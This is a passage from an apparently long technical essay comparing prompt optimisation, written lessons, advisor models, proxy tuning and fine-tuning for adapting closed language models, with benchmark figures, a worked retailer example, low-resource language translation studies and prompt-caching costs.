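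| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The paper's often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA had found its best prompt after 678.

More than 90% of GEPA's lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. The systems for these two tasks are nearly the same program, and on both, GEPA received written feedback listing the articles that were still missing, while GRPO received only a number. Agrawal and colleagues would say that using such feedback is the advantage of prompt search, since GRPO has to reduce it to a score. But the result also partly reflects how much information each method received.

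The training baseline was weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the main experiments, GRPO trained a small LoRA adapter, and 24,000 runs raised the HotpotQA score by only one point. The training may have been badly set up, although the researchers tried several settings by hand. They ran full fine-tuning only on a simplified version of HoVer, where GEPA's lead was about the same size. GRPO scored six points higher than GEPA on AIME, the task that depends most on reasoning. That test has only 30 questions, each asked five times, so the gap is nine answers out of 150.

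For GPT-4.1 Mini, a closed model, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2 and cost $86 for all six tasks. The study had no reinforcement learning result for this model, so it shows that prompt search can improve a closed model a good deal, but not that it improves the model more than training would.

### Keeping a list of lessons

GEPA rewrites a whole prompt at each step, which becomes risky as the prompt gets longer. In an example from *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model repeatedly rewrote its own notes on a set of tasks. At step 60 the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than the 63.7% the model scored with no notes.

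Their own method, ACE, keeps the notes as a list of separate lessons. One model attempts a task, another reads the attempt and draws lessons from it, and a third turns these into short entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries to the list and merges duplicates, so no model can accidentally lose lessons by summarising the whole list. Each entry also has counters for how often it helped or misled.

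Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which a model operates simulated apps such as email. DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open-weight model, averaged 42.4 with the standard prompt. Filling the prompt with worked examples raised this to 46.0, GEPA to 46.4, and ACE to 59.4. ACE still averaged 57.2 without access to the correct answers, because the model got feedback on whether its code had run.

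Their financial test is closer to the retailer's problem, since the model has to assign one of 139 labels to items in company reports. The standard prompt scored 70.7%, pasted examples 72.3%, GEPA 73.5% and ACE 78.3%. So the model gained more from written lessons based on the examples than from the examples themselves. However, when ACE had to learn during the test without correct labels, it scored 67.3%, which is lower than the standard prompt. The model couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and lessons drawn from wrong answers can do harm. The retailer wouldn't have this problem at first, because it has its staff's decisions, but it would if it added lessons from new complaints that nobody had checked.

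ACE works on closed models too. On the same financial labels, GPT-5.1 rose from 73.5% to 81.0% with ACE and to 74.5% with GEPA. Zhang and colleagues compared ACE only with other ways of writing prompts, so these results don't show how it would do against fine-tuning. They also point out that short instructions work better for some tasks, including HotpotQA. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) has a model improve the procedure for writing the notes as well as the notes themselves. It reports higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer trial runs.

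### Reinforcement learning without the training

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent team, uses the group comparison from GRPO without changing the model's weights. The model answers each problem five times. If some answers are right and others wrong, the model compares them and writes down why the right ones succeeded. It then adds this lesson to a library or uses it to edit or delete an existing lesson. The library is included in the prompt for the next round.

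The team spent about $18 on three rounds of practice on 100 mathematics problems with DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which could run code. The model's score rose from 67.9% to 73.3% on AIME 2025 and from 80.0% to 82.7% on AIME 2024. Its scores didn't improve when it made up the same number of lessons without attempting any problems.

The paper also reports that its method beats models with 32 billion weights whose reinforcement learning cost $10,000 or more. This is true but misleading, because DeepSeek, which has 671 billion weights, already outscored those models before it had any lessons. The best of the smaller models scored 67.0% on AIME 2024 and 59.8% on AIME 2025.

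When the models are of similar size, reinforcement learning helps much more than written lessons. The lessons raised Qwen3-32B's score by 4.4 points on AIME 2024 and 5.9 on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-32B's by up to 37 points on each, from almost the same starting scores. The two base models aren't identical, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Reinforcement learning seems to have given Qwen2.5-32B a skill that a list of tips could not. The lessons cost only $4, but they don't always help. On a web-search task, they lowered QwQ-32B's score from 27.5% to 25.5%.

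### Prompts that fit the test cases too well

If a search tries enough prompts on the same few cases, one prompt will score well by luck. Suppose the retailer tries 20 prompts that would each sort 80% of all complaints correctly, and scores them on 50 complaints. Each score will typically be off by about six points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score around 90%, even though all the prompts are equally good. Real candidate prompts make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes this selection noise in a study of GEPA and a related method, and links the real gains to how much room for improvement the starting prompt leaves.

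*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) measured how much of the gain from prompt search carries over to new cases. Across 17 runs that produced an edited prompt, accuracy rose by 7.9 points on the cases used for the search and by 5.2 on new ones, about two-thirds as much. In three of the 12 runs where accuracy improved on the search cases, it fell on the new ones, though only by one case each. Most of the prompts didn't copy text from the examples, so outright memorising isn't the main explanation for the gap.

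*MAGE* (2026) reports a much worse failure. With 30 training examples, GEPA's prompts scored 34.0% on new questions, while the prompt it started from scored 62.4%. The test had only 50 questions, but the drop equals about 14 of them, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. *MAGE* attributes the drop to overfitting to the small training set. The retailer has more than 30 examples, but not many more once it has set some aside for testing.

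The retailer should keep its last 50 complaints out of the search and use them to check that the new prompt beats the old one. Complaints about the same incident should all go in the same set. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) similarly divides its tasks so that no topic appears in more than one set, with 24 tasks for learning and 500 for testing. *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests how well models detect false citations, warns that prompt optimisers leak their examples by default, so it tells the model that writes the revisions to describe failures only in general terms.

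With that precaution, GEPA still improved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small closed model, on *HALLMARK*'s unseen citations. But Haiku didn't match the strongest models, even though they used the default prompt. Improving the prompt may therefore be a poor substitute for using a stronger model.

### Moving a prompt to another model

Any model can read a prompt, but wording that helps one model may not help another. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini, which raised its average score by 9.0 points. Optimising prompts directly on GPT-4.1 Mini raised it by 12.2 points, so most of the benefit carried over.

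Later results are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) moved prompts between 11 models on a task of judging whether one statement follows from another, and accuracy changed by −1.4% on average. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 transfers helped and 16 hurt. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) optimised a prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2, which then got every question right on an algebra test, but on Claude Sonnet 4.6 an ordinary handwritten prompt did better. (The percentages suggest tests of just 36 questions, so a few answers could reverse some of these results.)

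Transfer worked better in two other studies. *Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) tested image-reading prompts from three models on Qwen3.5-4B. They scored 1.2 to 2.8 points higher than a prompt optimised directly for Qwen3.5-4B by an older method, but lower than one optimised for it by the paper's new method. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) searches for prompts that make creative writing more varied. Its transferred prompts kept 84–112% of the gains on three of the models, but only about two-thirds of the diversity gain on the small Qwen3-1.7B.

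One likely reason for the difference is that only part of an optimised prompt describes the task, such as what a search system needs or how the retailer's staff treat missing parcels. That part is just as true for another model, while the rest corrects the tendencies of one model. Judging whether one statement follows from another needs little explanation, so prompts for it may consist mostly of such corrections. *APO-DD* (2026), which fits this view, optimised prompts that help a model separate overlapping conversations, then moved them from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma-4-12B. The versions that changed the task instructions still helped in nearly every setting, but those that changed another part of the prompt mostly did worse than the original. The retailer can keep the rules about queues when it changes models, but it should run the search again for everything else.

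### A small model that advises a large one

A fixed prompt gives the closed model the same advice for every complaint. A developer can instead train a small open-weight model to write advice for each complaint, then add that advice to the closed model's prompt. This still involves changing weights, but in a model the developer controls.

*Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (2023) introduced an early trained helper, a small model that writes a short hint for the closed model, such as a list of keywords that a summary should contain. The small model first learns from hints that people or simple rules picked out, so a developer needs examples of good hints before starting.

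Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, remove that requirement. Their advisor has weights φ and writes advice a for each input x. The closed model then answers from

p(y | a, x; θ), with a drawn from q(a | x; φ)

A scoring function rates the final answer, and GRPO updates φ to make advice that led to high-scoring answers more likely, while θ stays fixed. Nobody has to specify what good advice looks like. For hard tasks, the closed model makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the closed model revises it.

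One test asked for the tax owed by a fictional person, given the full filing instructions. GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% right on its own. Advice from an untrained advisor reduced this to 52.0%, and GEPA raised it only to 58.4%. With the trained advisor, GPT-4.1 mini scored 76.8%. Asawa and colleagues then gave the same advisor to GPT-5.2 without further training, and its score rose from 67.2% to 85.6%. (The 27.4% improvement in the paper's abstract is this 18.4-point gain divided by the starting score.) The test had only 25 cases, so the gain amounts to between four and five more correct answers.

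Training on a cheap model first matters because the method needs so many calls. With 200 examples, 20 passes and eight pieces of advice per example, training requires

200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000

calls to the model that receives the advice. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model. But what helps a weak model may be of little use to a strong one. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, an advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. GPT-5 could already do most of what the advisor had learned to help with.

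Advisors did particularly well at learning unstated preferences. In one task, the model wrote reviews for five named users, and the only feedback was a score for how well each review suited its reader. On tasks of this kind, GPT-5 scored 40–60% with a fixed prompt, including one from GEPA, and at least 85% with an advisor. A fixed prompt could have worked in the review task by listing what each user liked, but GEPA did not find one. Prompt search did best against reinforcement learning when the feedback explained what was wrong. Here the feedback was only a score, and reinforcement learning did better.

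The retailer would gain little from an advisor. If a small model can learn to write "the parcel is missing, so staff would choose delivery", it could output "delivery" itself, and the closed model would be unnecessary. Advisors make more sense when the closed model uses the advice for a task the small model couldn't do, such as working through a tax return.

### Adding a small model's training to a large model's answers

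*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) combines the models at the level of probabilities. It needs two copies of a small model, one fine-tuned on the task and one not. At each step, the method multiplies the large model's probability for a token by how much fine-tuning changed that token's probability in the small model:

p_new ∝ p_large × (p_small, tuned / p_small, untuned)

where ∝ means that the results are then rescaled to add up to 1. Say the large model gives a complaint 0.52 for "billing" and 0.45 for "delivery". Fine-tuning has moved the small model from 0.6 to 0.3 on billing and from 0.3 to 0.6 on delivery. The large model's figures become 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26 and 0.45 × 2 = 0.90. If we ignore the other queues and rescale, delivery wins with 0.78.

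In the main experiment, the small model was Llama 2 7B and its fine-tuned copy was Meta's chat version. Without changing the larger models' weights, proxy tuning gave Llama 2 13B 91% of the improvement that Meta got by training it directly, and Llama 2 70B 88%. Both shares are higher than prompt search achieved on mathematics.

The method needs the large model's token probabilities, which many APIs don't return. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* applied the method to GPT-3.5 using only the five most likely tokens at each step. That would be enough for the retailer, which has five queues and needs one short label. For a longer answer, the developer must choose each token from the combined probabilities and have the large model continue from it. This is impractical if the API doesn't accept partly written answers, as with Google's recent Flash models, even if it returns probabilities.

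### How much of the gain needs new weights

Soylu, Potts and Khattab (2024), in *Fine-Tuning and Prompt Optimization*, tested prompt search, fine-tuning and a combination of the two on the same models. Their prompt search picks a few worked examples for the prompt from the model's own attempts that reached the right answer. Their fine-tuning trains a LoRA adapter on the model's successful attempts too. The combined method searches for a prompt, uses it to produce better attempts, fine-tunes on them, and then searches for a new prompt for the updated weights. They also tried shorter sequences of these steps.

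The tests covered HotPotQA, school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and a classic dataset of iris flowers, in which the model identifies the species from a plant's measurements. The percentages correct, averaged over three runs, were:

| Task and model | Start | Prompt search | Fine-tuning | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, Mistral 7B | 17.2 | 33.8 | 22.9 | 37.6 |
| HotPotQA, Llama 2 7B | 13.2 | 33.3 | 12.2 | 34.8 |
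| HotPotQA, Llama 3 8B | 31.6 | 46.9 | 34.8 | 46.7 |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 40.3 | 46.4 | 40.7 | 48.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama 2 7B | 24.0 | 26.0 | 24.0 | 27.3 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 8B | 72.7 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 78.9 |
| Iris, Mistral 7B | 26.0 | 57.3 | 29.3 | 66.7 |
| Iris, Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 56.7 | – | 65.3 |
| Iris, Llama 3 8B | 48.0 | 79.3 | 37.3 | 79.3 |

A combination did best in seven of the nine rows. In the other two, both with Llama 3, prompt search alone was enough (on the iris data it reached 82.0% after a second round). Even where combining helped, one round of prompt search had already produced 61% to 93% of the total gain. A developer with text-only access can still get that part of the gain.

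That share probably overstates how well prompting compares with fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning in this study was weak. The model had to produce its own training data, and with the starting prompt it often got few answers right. Llama 2 got none of the iris questions right, so it had no data to train on. If people had supplied correct solutions, as the retailer's staff have, fine-tuning might have done much better. On AIME, the 32-billion-weight model gained only about an eighth to a sixth as much from written lessons as its counterpart did from expensive reinforcement learning. An API user can therefore expect to recover most of the gain when the model mainly lacks information about the task, and much less when it lacks the skill.

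Developers can also use the rest of Soylu and colleagues' method if the provider runs a tuning service. They could search for a prompt on Gemini 3.5 Flash, have Google fine-tune the model on the attempts that succeeded, and search again on the tuned version.

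## Learning new facts, languages and rules from the prompt

A model needs little new knowledge to sort complaints. To answer them as well, it would need three kinds of new knowledge from the retailer. The first is isolated facts, such as the change in the returns period from 30 days to 60 in March. The second is a connected body of knowledge, such as the retailer's furniture manuals, where one answer may depend on several pages. The third is procedures, such as the steps for approving a refund. A model can use a fact by finding it and repeating it, but it has to combine the parts of a body of knowledge, and it has to apply the general steps of a procedure to cases that the instructions don't mention.

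### New facts and what it costs to train on them

Sanders and Ng both advise developers to put facts in the prompt. Much of the evidence against fine-tuning models on facts comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024). A hallucination is a fluent but false statement.

The researchers first tested which facts a mid-sized version of PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different examples. They took the model's most probable answer to each prompt and 16 more sampled at random, for a total of 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right. This was the case for 36% of the questions, including one about where a place called Benedict is (Hubbard County).

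Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on other questions usually peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. By 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped. A simple formula fits the results well:

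accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3·k − 8.3·u

Here k is the number of known facts the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the same fraction for unknown facts. If half the training set is unknown to the model, and it has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unknown half, then k is 0.45 and u is 0.05, so the formula gives 39.8%. When it has learned everything, both are 0.5 and the formula gives 36.4%.

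The damage was much worse when every training fact was unknown to the model. On questions where its most probable answer had always been correct before training, the model got only 55.8% right after 50 passes, compared with 95.6% if training stopped at the best point.

These test questions were not about the training facts, so the drop measures harm to what the model already knew. The model did eventually learn the new facts. Gekhman and colleagues suggest stopping training early or removing unknown facts from the training set. Both reduce the harm, but mainly because they keep the model from learning the new facts, so neither helps a retailer that wants to teach the model its new returns period.

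PaLM 2 is an old model, and the experiment mixed many types of fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) separates the types and cites Ovadia and others (2023) among earlier studies that linked new knowledge to hallucination. It also describes a 2025 finding that after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more probable even where they are irrelevant, which may explain the harm. For example, a model trained on the new returns period might write "60 days" when a customer asks about a warranty.

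Retrieval leaves the model's other knowledge intact because it doesn't change the weights. Putting facts in the prompt also largely avoids the reversal curse. Augmented fine-tuning does too, but Lampinen and colleagues tested it mainly with questions about invented facts, so those tests don't show whether it preserves the model's older knowledge. Isolated facts are better put in the prompt than trained into the weights, as long as the search finds the right ones.

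### A language from one book

A language is a good test of a connected body of knowledge, because a single sentence may require several words and rules together. About 130 people speak Kalamang, most of them on an island off West Papua in Indonesia, and there is almost no Kalamang text on the internet. The linguist Eline Visser published a 500-page grammar of the language in 2022, which Tanzer and others turned into a benchmark called Machine Translation from One Book. The model gets the grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences, and must translate new sentences between Kalamang and English.

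The benchmark uses chrF, a score from 0 to 100 that measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation in short sequences of characters. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports three earlier scores for translation into Kalamang. Tanzer and others reached 45.8 with a prompt shortened to fit the context windows of the time. A human linguist scored 57.0 on the same task. Google later gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the entire book, which fit in its million-token context window, and reported 59.1.

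This looks like strong support for Amodei's view that models really learn in context. Without any materials, GPT-4.1 scores only 17.4, so most of the score must come from the prompt. The comparison with the linguist is weaker evidence. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that each direction had only 50 test sentences, all short and easy, and that the linguist may have picked up Kalamang from the test itself. Google's human rater was the same linguist, who isn't fluent and rated their own translations alongside the model's.

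### Explanations or example sentences

Aycock and colleagues asked which part of the book a model learns from. A grammar contains explanations and examples. One example in Visser's book is "Bal se sorat koraru", which means "The dog has bitten the fish". Notes under each word show that *sor* is "fish" and that the ending *-at* marks it as the object. The explanations describe such endings in general terms, for readers trained in linguistics.

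They separated the two and gave them to Gemini 1.5 Flash in different combinations. They scored the results with chrF++, which also takes word order into account, so these scores can't be compared with the chrF scores above. The token counts in the table are close to word counts, and the model's own token counts would be higher.

| What the prompt contained | Tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
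|---|---|---|---|
| No materials | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's examples | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The book's explanations | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Examples fetched for each word to be translated | 850 | 38.9 | 33.4 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 extra sentence pairs | 113,400 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| The book's sentence pairs, word list and the same extra pairs | 29,400 | 40.7 | 46.6 |

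The book's explanations did not improve translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but the gap shrank to 0.7 points when Aycock and colleagues laid out the examples more cleanly, with their word-by-word notes.

The researchers think vocabulary accounts for most of the differences. The share of the test sentences' words that appears in the prompt correlates strongly with the score (0.92 for translation into Kalamang). Even the explanations contain 35% of the Kalamang words needed, which may be why they work better than no material at all. This suggests the model used the grammar mainly to look up words and phrases, rather than to learn the rules of the language.

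One pair of results doesn't fit. All the book's sentence pairs together cover 46.3% of the Kalamang words, and so do the examples fetched word by word, because both draw on the same sentences. Yet the fetched examples scored 38.9 and the full set only 26.6. The full set took up 15,600 tokens instead of 850, so the likeliest explanation is that irrelevant sentences got in the way. (Into English, the two were level.)

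Grammatical explanations may be better suited to tasks other than translation. To check, Aycock and colleagues had the model write the word-by-word notes itself, which is closer to what a grammar teaches. It labelled 45.4% of the word parts correctly with the examples in its prompt, 40.1% with the whole book and 21.0% with the explanations alone. Adding a long standardised list of the language's features, such as whether it has definite articles, to the examples gave the best result, 46.1%, but this was only 0.7 percentage points better than the examples alone.

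This study also includes a rare comparison of prompting and fine-tuning as ways to teach the same closed model new knowledge. Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the book's roughly 1,200 sentence pairs. The tuned model scored 20.2 when translating into Kalamang and 19.3 into English, while the untuned model scored 26.6 and 33.1 with the same pairs in its prompt. The researchers suspect Gemini was hard to tune for this task because it had already been trained extensively to follow instructions.

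Training helped other models more. NLLB, a translation model from Meta, has 1.3 billion weights and already covered about 200 languages. After an hour of training on one chip, it scored 34.2 into Kalamang, well above Gemini with the same pairs in its prompt, and 28.6 into English, somewhat below Gemini. Llama 3.1 8B did best with both methods. A version fine-tuned on the pairs scored 18.5 into Kalamang alone and 28.8 when the annotated pairs were also in its prompt. So a small model already trained on similar tasks may be worth fine-tuning even when a large closed model isn't.

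### A harder language test

Shaw and colleagues repeated the Kalamang experiment with GPT-4.1. The model scored 44.7 chrF with the grammar, 56.7 with sentence pairs and 58.2 with both, and the last two scores are too close to rank. They also tested Kanuri, which has about 9.7 million speakers in central Africa but little digital text. They scanned a 373-page grammar, extracted its 2,001 sentence pairs and wrote new test sentences around words from a dictionary. The test sentences were more like ordinary prose than the Kalamang ones. One says that a vendor's competitive prices can make the difference between a sale and a lost customer.

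GPT-4.1 scored 13.6 on these sentences with no help. It scored 17.7 with the dictionary and the whole grammar, and 19.2 with the dictionary and the sentence pairs. A human linguist who knew no Kanuri scored 19.3 on 102 of the sentences, using the grammar and the dictionary. The model again matched a trained person, but this time both scored poorly.

Character overlap is a crude measure, so Shaw and colleagues also had native speakers translate the translations back into English. An English speaker then compared each back-translation with a native translator's version and chose the one closer to the original meaning. A translation as good as the native translator's would win half the time. The model given sentence pairs won about 14% of the time, and the linguist about 13%. In one of the model's failures, advice to stay away from a person shouting in public came back as advice to keep informed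 whoever investigates where meetings take place.

The high Kalamang scores therefore largely reflect how easy the sentences were. GPT-4.1 scored 32.6 on simple Kanuri sentences from a language course, much higher than on the dictionary sentences. The weakness of explanations seems to be more general. According to Shaw and colleagues, *Back to School* (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 16 languages, and in all but three cases the model translated better with a dictionary and sentence pairs than with the full grammar.

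If this carries over to the retailer's furniture manuals, a page of questions that staff have already answered may help the model more than another chapter of description. But Aycock and colleagues caution that their results concern translation and don't show that models fail to understand books in general. A company's rules are usually fewer and more explicit than the thousands of small regularities in a language, which a reader must apply all at once.

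### Following rules from a document

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether models can learn rules and procedures from the prompt. Domain experts wrote 500 sets of material and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. Some of the material is invented, such as the legal system of a fictional country, some is altered real content, and some is too obscure or recent for the models to have learned. The input averages 10,400 tokens, and each set took about 20 hours to prepare. Without the material, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks.

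In one task, the model gets the manual for a fictional drone delivery service. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous goods and demands that the model skip the safety checks by using a function that doesn't exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use it, but the plan it offered instead left out the airspace request the manual requires, as well as the drone's number and the destination. It met two of the four criteria, and a solution must meet all four to count.

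In February 2026 the best of ten models was GPT-5.1, which solved 23.7% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1%, and the average was 17.2%. A newer model wasn't always better, since GPT-5.2 managed only 18.1%. (GPT-5.5 and the Gemini 4 models came later, so these scores may understate what a developer can get now.)

The scoring makes the models look worse than they are. A task has 16.6 criteria on average. If a model met each one with a probability of 0.917, independently of the others, it would solve

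0.917^16.6 ≈ 0.237

or 23.7% of the tasks. In practice failures probably cluster, in which case the model meets a smaller share of the criteria than that, but it is still likely to get most of an answer right. For some jobs this is good enough. For others, such as a delivery that needs permission to fly, one missing step makes the whole answer useless.

Results also vary with the kind of rule. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required applying regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. Most models solved less than 15% of the tasks that used new systems of mathematical notation. Models averaged 11.8% on the hardest category, which required discovering a pattern in data or working inside a simulated environment. The retailer's refund procedure is most like the regulations.

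More than half of each model's failed answers ignored something relevant in the material, and at least 60% misapplied something. Later work confirms that the models had the information they needed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the requirements it examined to the task or the material, most of them to explicit statements. It also tested twelve existing methods meant to improve on a plain prompt containing everything, and they helped little. *CLBench-V* (2026) extends this kind of test to charts, maps and screenshots. It separates finding evidence, applying new information and learning new knowledge, and treats the last as the hardest.

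*CL-bench* is good evidence that prompting often fails with complicated new rules. It doesn't show that fine-tuning would do better, because Dou and colleagues didn't fine-tune any of the models on the material.

### Training a model on instructions

What would happen if the retailer fine-tuned a model on the text of its refund procedure? Write s for the instructions, c for their name, x for a new case and y for the correct result. Ordinary training on the text raises

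p(s | c; θ)

which makes the model better at reciting the instructions. To carry them out when they aren't in the prompt, the model needs a high value for

p(y | c, x; θ)

and training on the text doesn't raise this directly. It is the same sort of gap as in the reversal curse.

Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025), in *Programming by Backprop*, looked for a way to overcome it. They generated short Python programs with made-up names, each of which turns one whole number into another through a series of arithmetic steps. They first trained Qwen3 14B, an open-weight model, on the text of 100 programs together with 30 worked runs of each, and then on the text of 100 other programs without any runs. Finally, they asked the model to run programs from the second group by name, with no program text in the prompt.

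The model gave the right result 37% of the time. When trained with only one of the two stages, it was very rarely or never right. Apparently the model has to learn how a program's text relates to its behaviour before training on more program text helps. After that, training on a single program's text worked about as well as training on up to 100 worked runs. But the first stage used 3,000 worked runs, so the saving only matters to a developer with many procedures to teach.

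The reverse order also worked. Cook and colleagues trained the model on all the texts first and then on worked runs of half the programs, and the model could then use the other half too. Reinforcement learning was more effective for this second step than supervised training, which at first led the model to memorise the runs.

Putting the program in the prompt was still more reliable than either kind of training. The models also learned more from code than from the same steps in English, so training would probably work less well for a retailer whose refund procedure is written in English.

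Training did have one clear use. Cook and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service to apply invented ciphers, which shift each letter by some number of places. When most of the worked examples used the same shift, the model did worse on other shifts. Training on the cipher's code made it more consistent, and a mixture of code and examples did best. The same reasoning applies to a prompt, where the retailer could include past decisions to show the model common cases and refund rules to cover rare ones.

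### Long prompts and incomplete searches

The context window limits how much a prompt can hold, though that limit is now high. The Kanuri grammar takes over 300,000 tokens, and three grammars of that length would fit in the million-token window of a Gemini 4 model. The smaller window of Llama 3.1 8B couldn't hold the whole Kalamang book. If a company has thousands of manuals, they will exceed any current window.

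Accuracy tends to fall long before the context window is full. On *CL-bench*, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate was over 20 points lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest, and the other models Dou and colleagues plotted also declined. Longer inputs may also come with harder tasks, so length may not be the only cause. The Kalamang result is clearer evidence of length's effect, because the model and the test sentences were the same and only the amount of surrounding text changed.

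Lampinen and colleagues could avoid the problem by leaving out most of their articles, because the articles repeated many of the facts. The same approach could fail with a manual, which may state a vital rule only once.

*Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) found that most models translate much worse once the text reaches 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. A developer who wants a whole manual translated into Portuguese should probably send it in pieces, even if it all fits in the context window.

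Retrieval keeps the prompt short, but it can miss relevant material that the user doesn't mention. In the drone task, the user asks for a delivery and never mentions airspace, so a search for passages similar to the request would find the navigation commands and could easily miss the safety module. Similarly, a search for "fish" in the Kalamang book finds sentences about fish, but not the rule for marking an object, because no word in the English sentence refers to that rule.

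The linguist who translated into Kanuri dealt with this by searching in steps, first breaking each sentence into its grammatical parts, then looking up the words, and then using the table of contents to decide which sections of the grammar to read. A model with search tools can work this way too, but it needs more calls. The retailer could also include in every prompt the few rules that apply to every case, and fetch only the rest. But Gemini had the entire drone manual in its prompt and still left out the airspace request, so a better search wouldn't have prevented that failure.

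### Keeping what the model has read

A model loses whatever it learns from a prompt when the prompt ends. This hardly matters for documents, since the developer can send them again. It matters more for conclusions the model reaches while working, for example that customers who write "the feet are loose" nearly always have one particular sofa.

The usual answer is written memory, as in Agentic Context Engineering. The model saves notes in a file, and the developer's software adds them to later prompts. But a note contains only what seemed important when the model wrote it. The Claude Code summaries that Patel complained about had the same problem.

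A developer can instead keep the full record of past sessions and fetch the relevant ones. "Latent learning" (Lampinen and others, 2025) argues for a similar approach, in which episodic memory complements learning in the weights by "enabling flexible reuse of experiences". Suppose a customer's sofa wouldn't fit in the lift, and the model arranged a refund. The model might write the note "refunded, sofa too large". The full conversation also includes the size of the lift, which would help if somebody later asked which sofas suit a flat in the same building. The software still has to find that conversation, so the weakness of retrieval still applies. Notes and full records work well together, since a short note can point to the conversation it came from.

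Other methods store documents as numbers instead of text. As a transformer reads a prompt, its attention heads save lists of numbers for each token, called the cache, and reuse them when the model writes its answer. *Cartridges* (2025) trains a much smaller cache to replace the one that a long document would produce. This is similar to the trained prefixes discussed earlier, but its purpose is to hold a document's content. One of its tests uses Kalamang, for which the grammar chapters, sentences and word list together are too long for a Llama 3 model's context window.

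*SIEVE* (2026) puts the knowledge into the weights instead. It splits the source material into small units, which for Kalamang are single grammar rules, example sentences and groups of word translations. The Kalamang material is about 50,000 tokens plus about 375 sentence pairs, which would otherwise all have to go into every prompt.

A developer with text-only access can't use either method. To train a cache, the developer has to compute how each number in it affects the model's answers, then load the finished numbers into the attention heads. A text-only API allows neither step. (The prompt caching that providers sell doesn't shrink the document.) An adapter has to attach to the model's weight matrices, which are on the provider's servers. With a tuning service, the developer could get some of the benefit by writing questions and answers about the documents and training on those, though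 the PaLM 2 results are a reason to check for other errors afterwards. Without a tuning service, the developer can compress only the text itself.

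## Cost, speed and how long an adaptation lasts

A provider charges for the examples in a prompt every time the developer sends them. Suppose the retailer's staff add a note to each of the 200 sorted complaints explaining why they chose that queue, so that a case takes 250 tokens instead of 100. The cases now add 50,000 tokens to every request. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave a price of $2 per million input tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced model. OpenAI kept the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, which it launched on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. The examples therefore cost

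50,000 × $2 / 1,000,000 = $0.10

per request, or $10,000 for 100,000 requests.

### What caching saves

Prompt caching can remove most of that cost: when prompts begin with the same text, the provider reuses its stored computation for that text. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens read from the cache, so the examples cost half a cent per request, or $500 for 100,000 requests.

Writing to the cache costs $2.50 per million tokens instead of the usual $2 for input, so each write of the examples costs 12.5 cents. The entry lasts at least 30 minutes, and each read keeps it valid for at least another 30. If the retailer gets 100,000 complaints a year, it gets 274 a day, or one every two or three minutes in a 12-hour day, so one write each morning should be enough. These daily writes cost $46 a year and bring the total to about $544.

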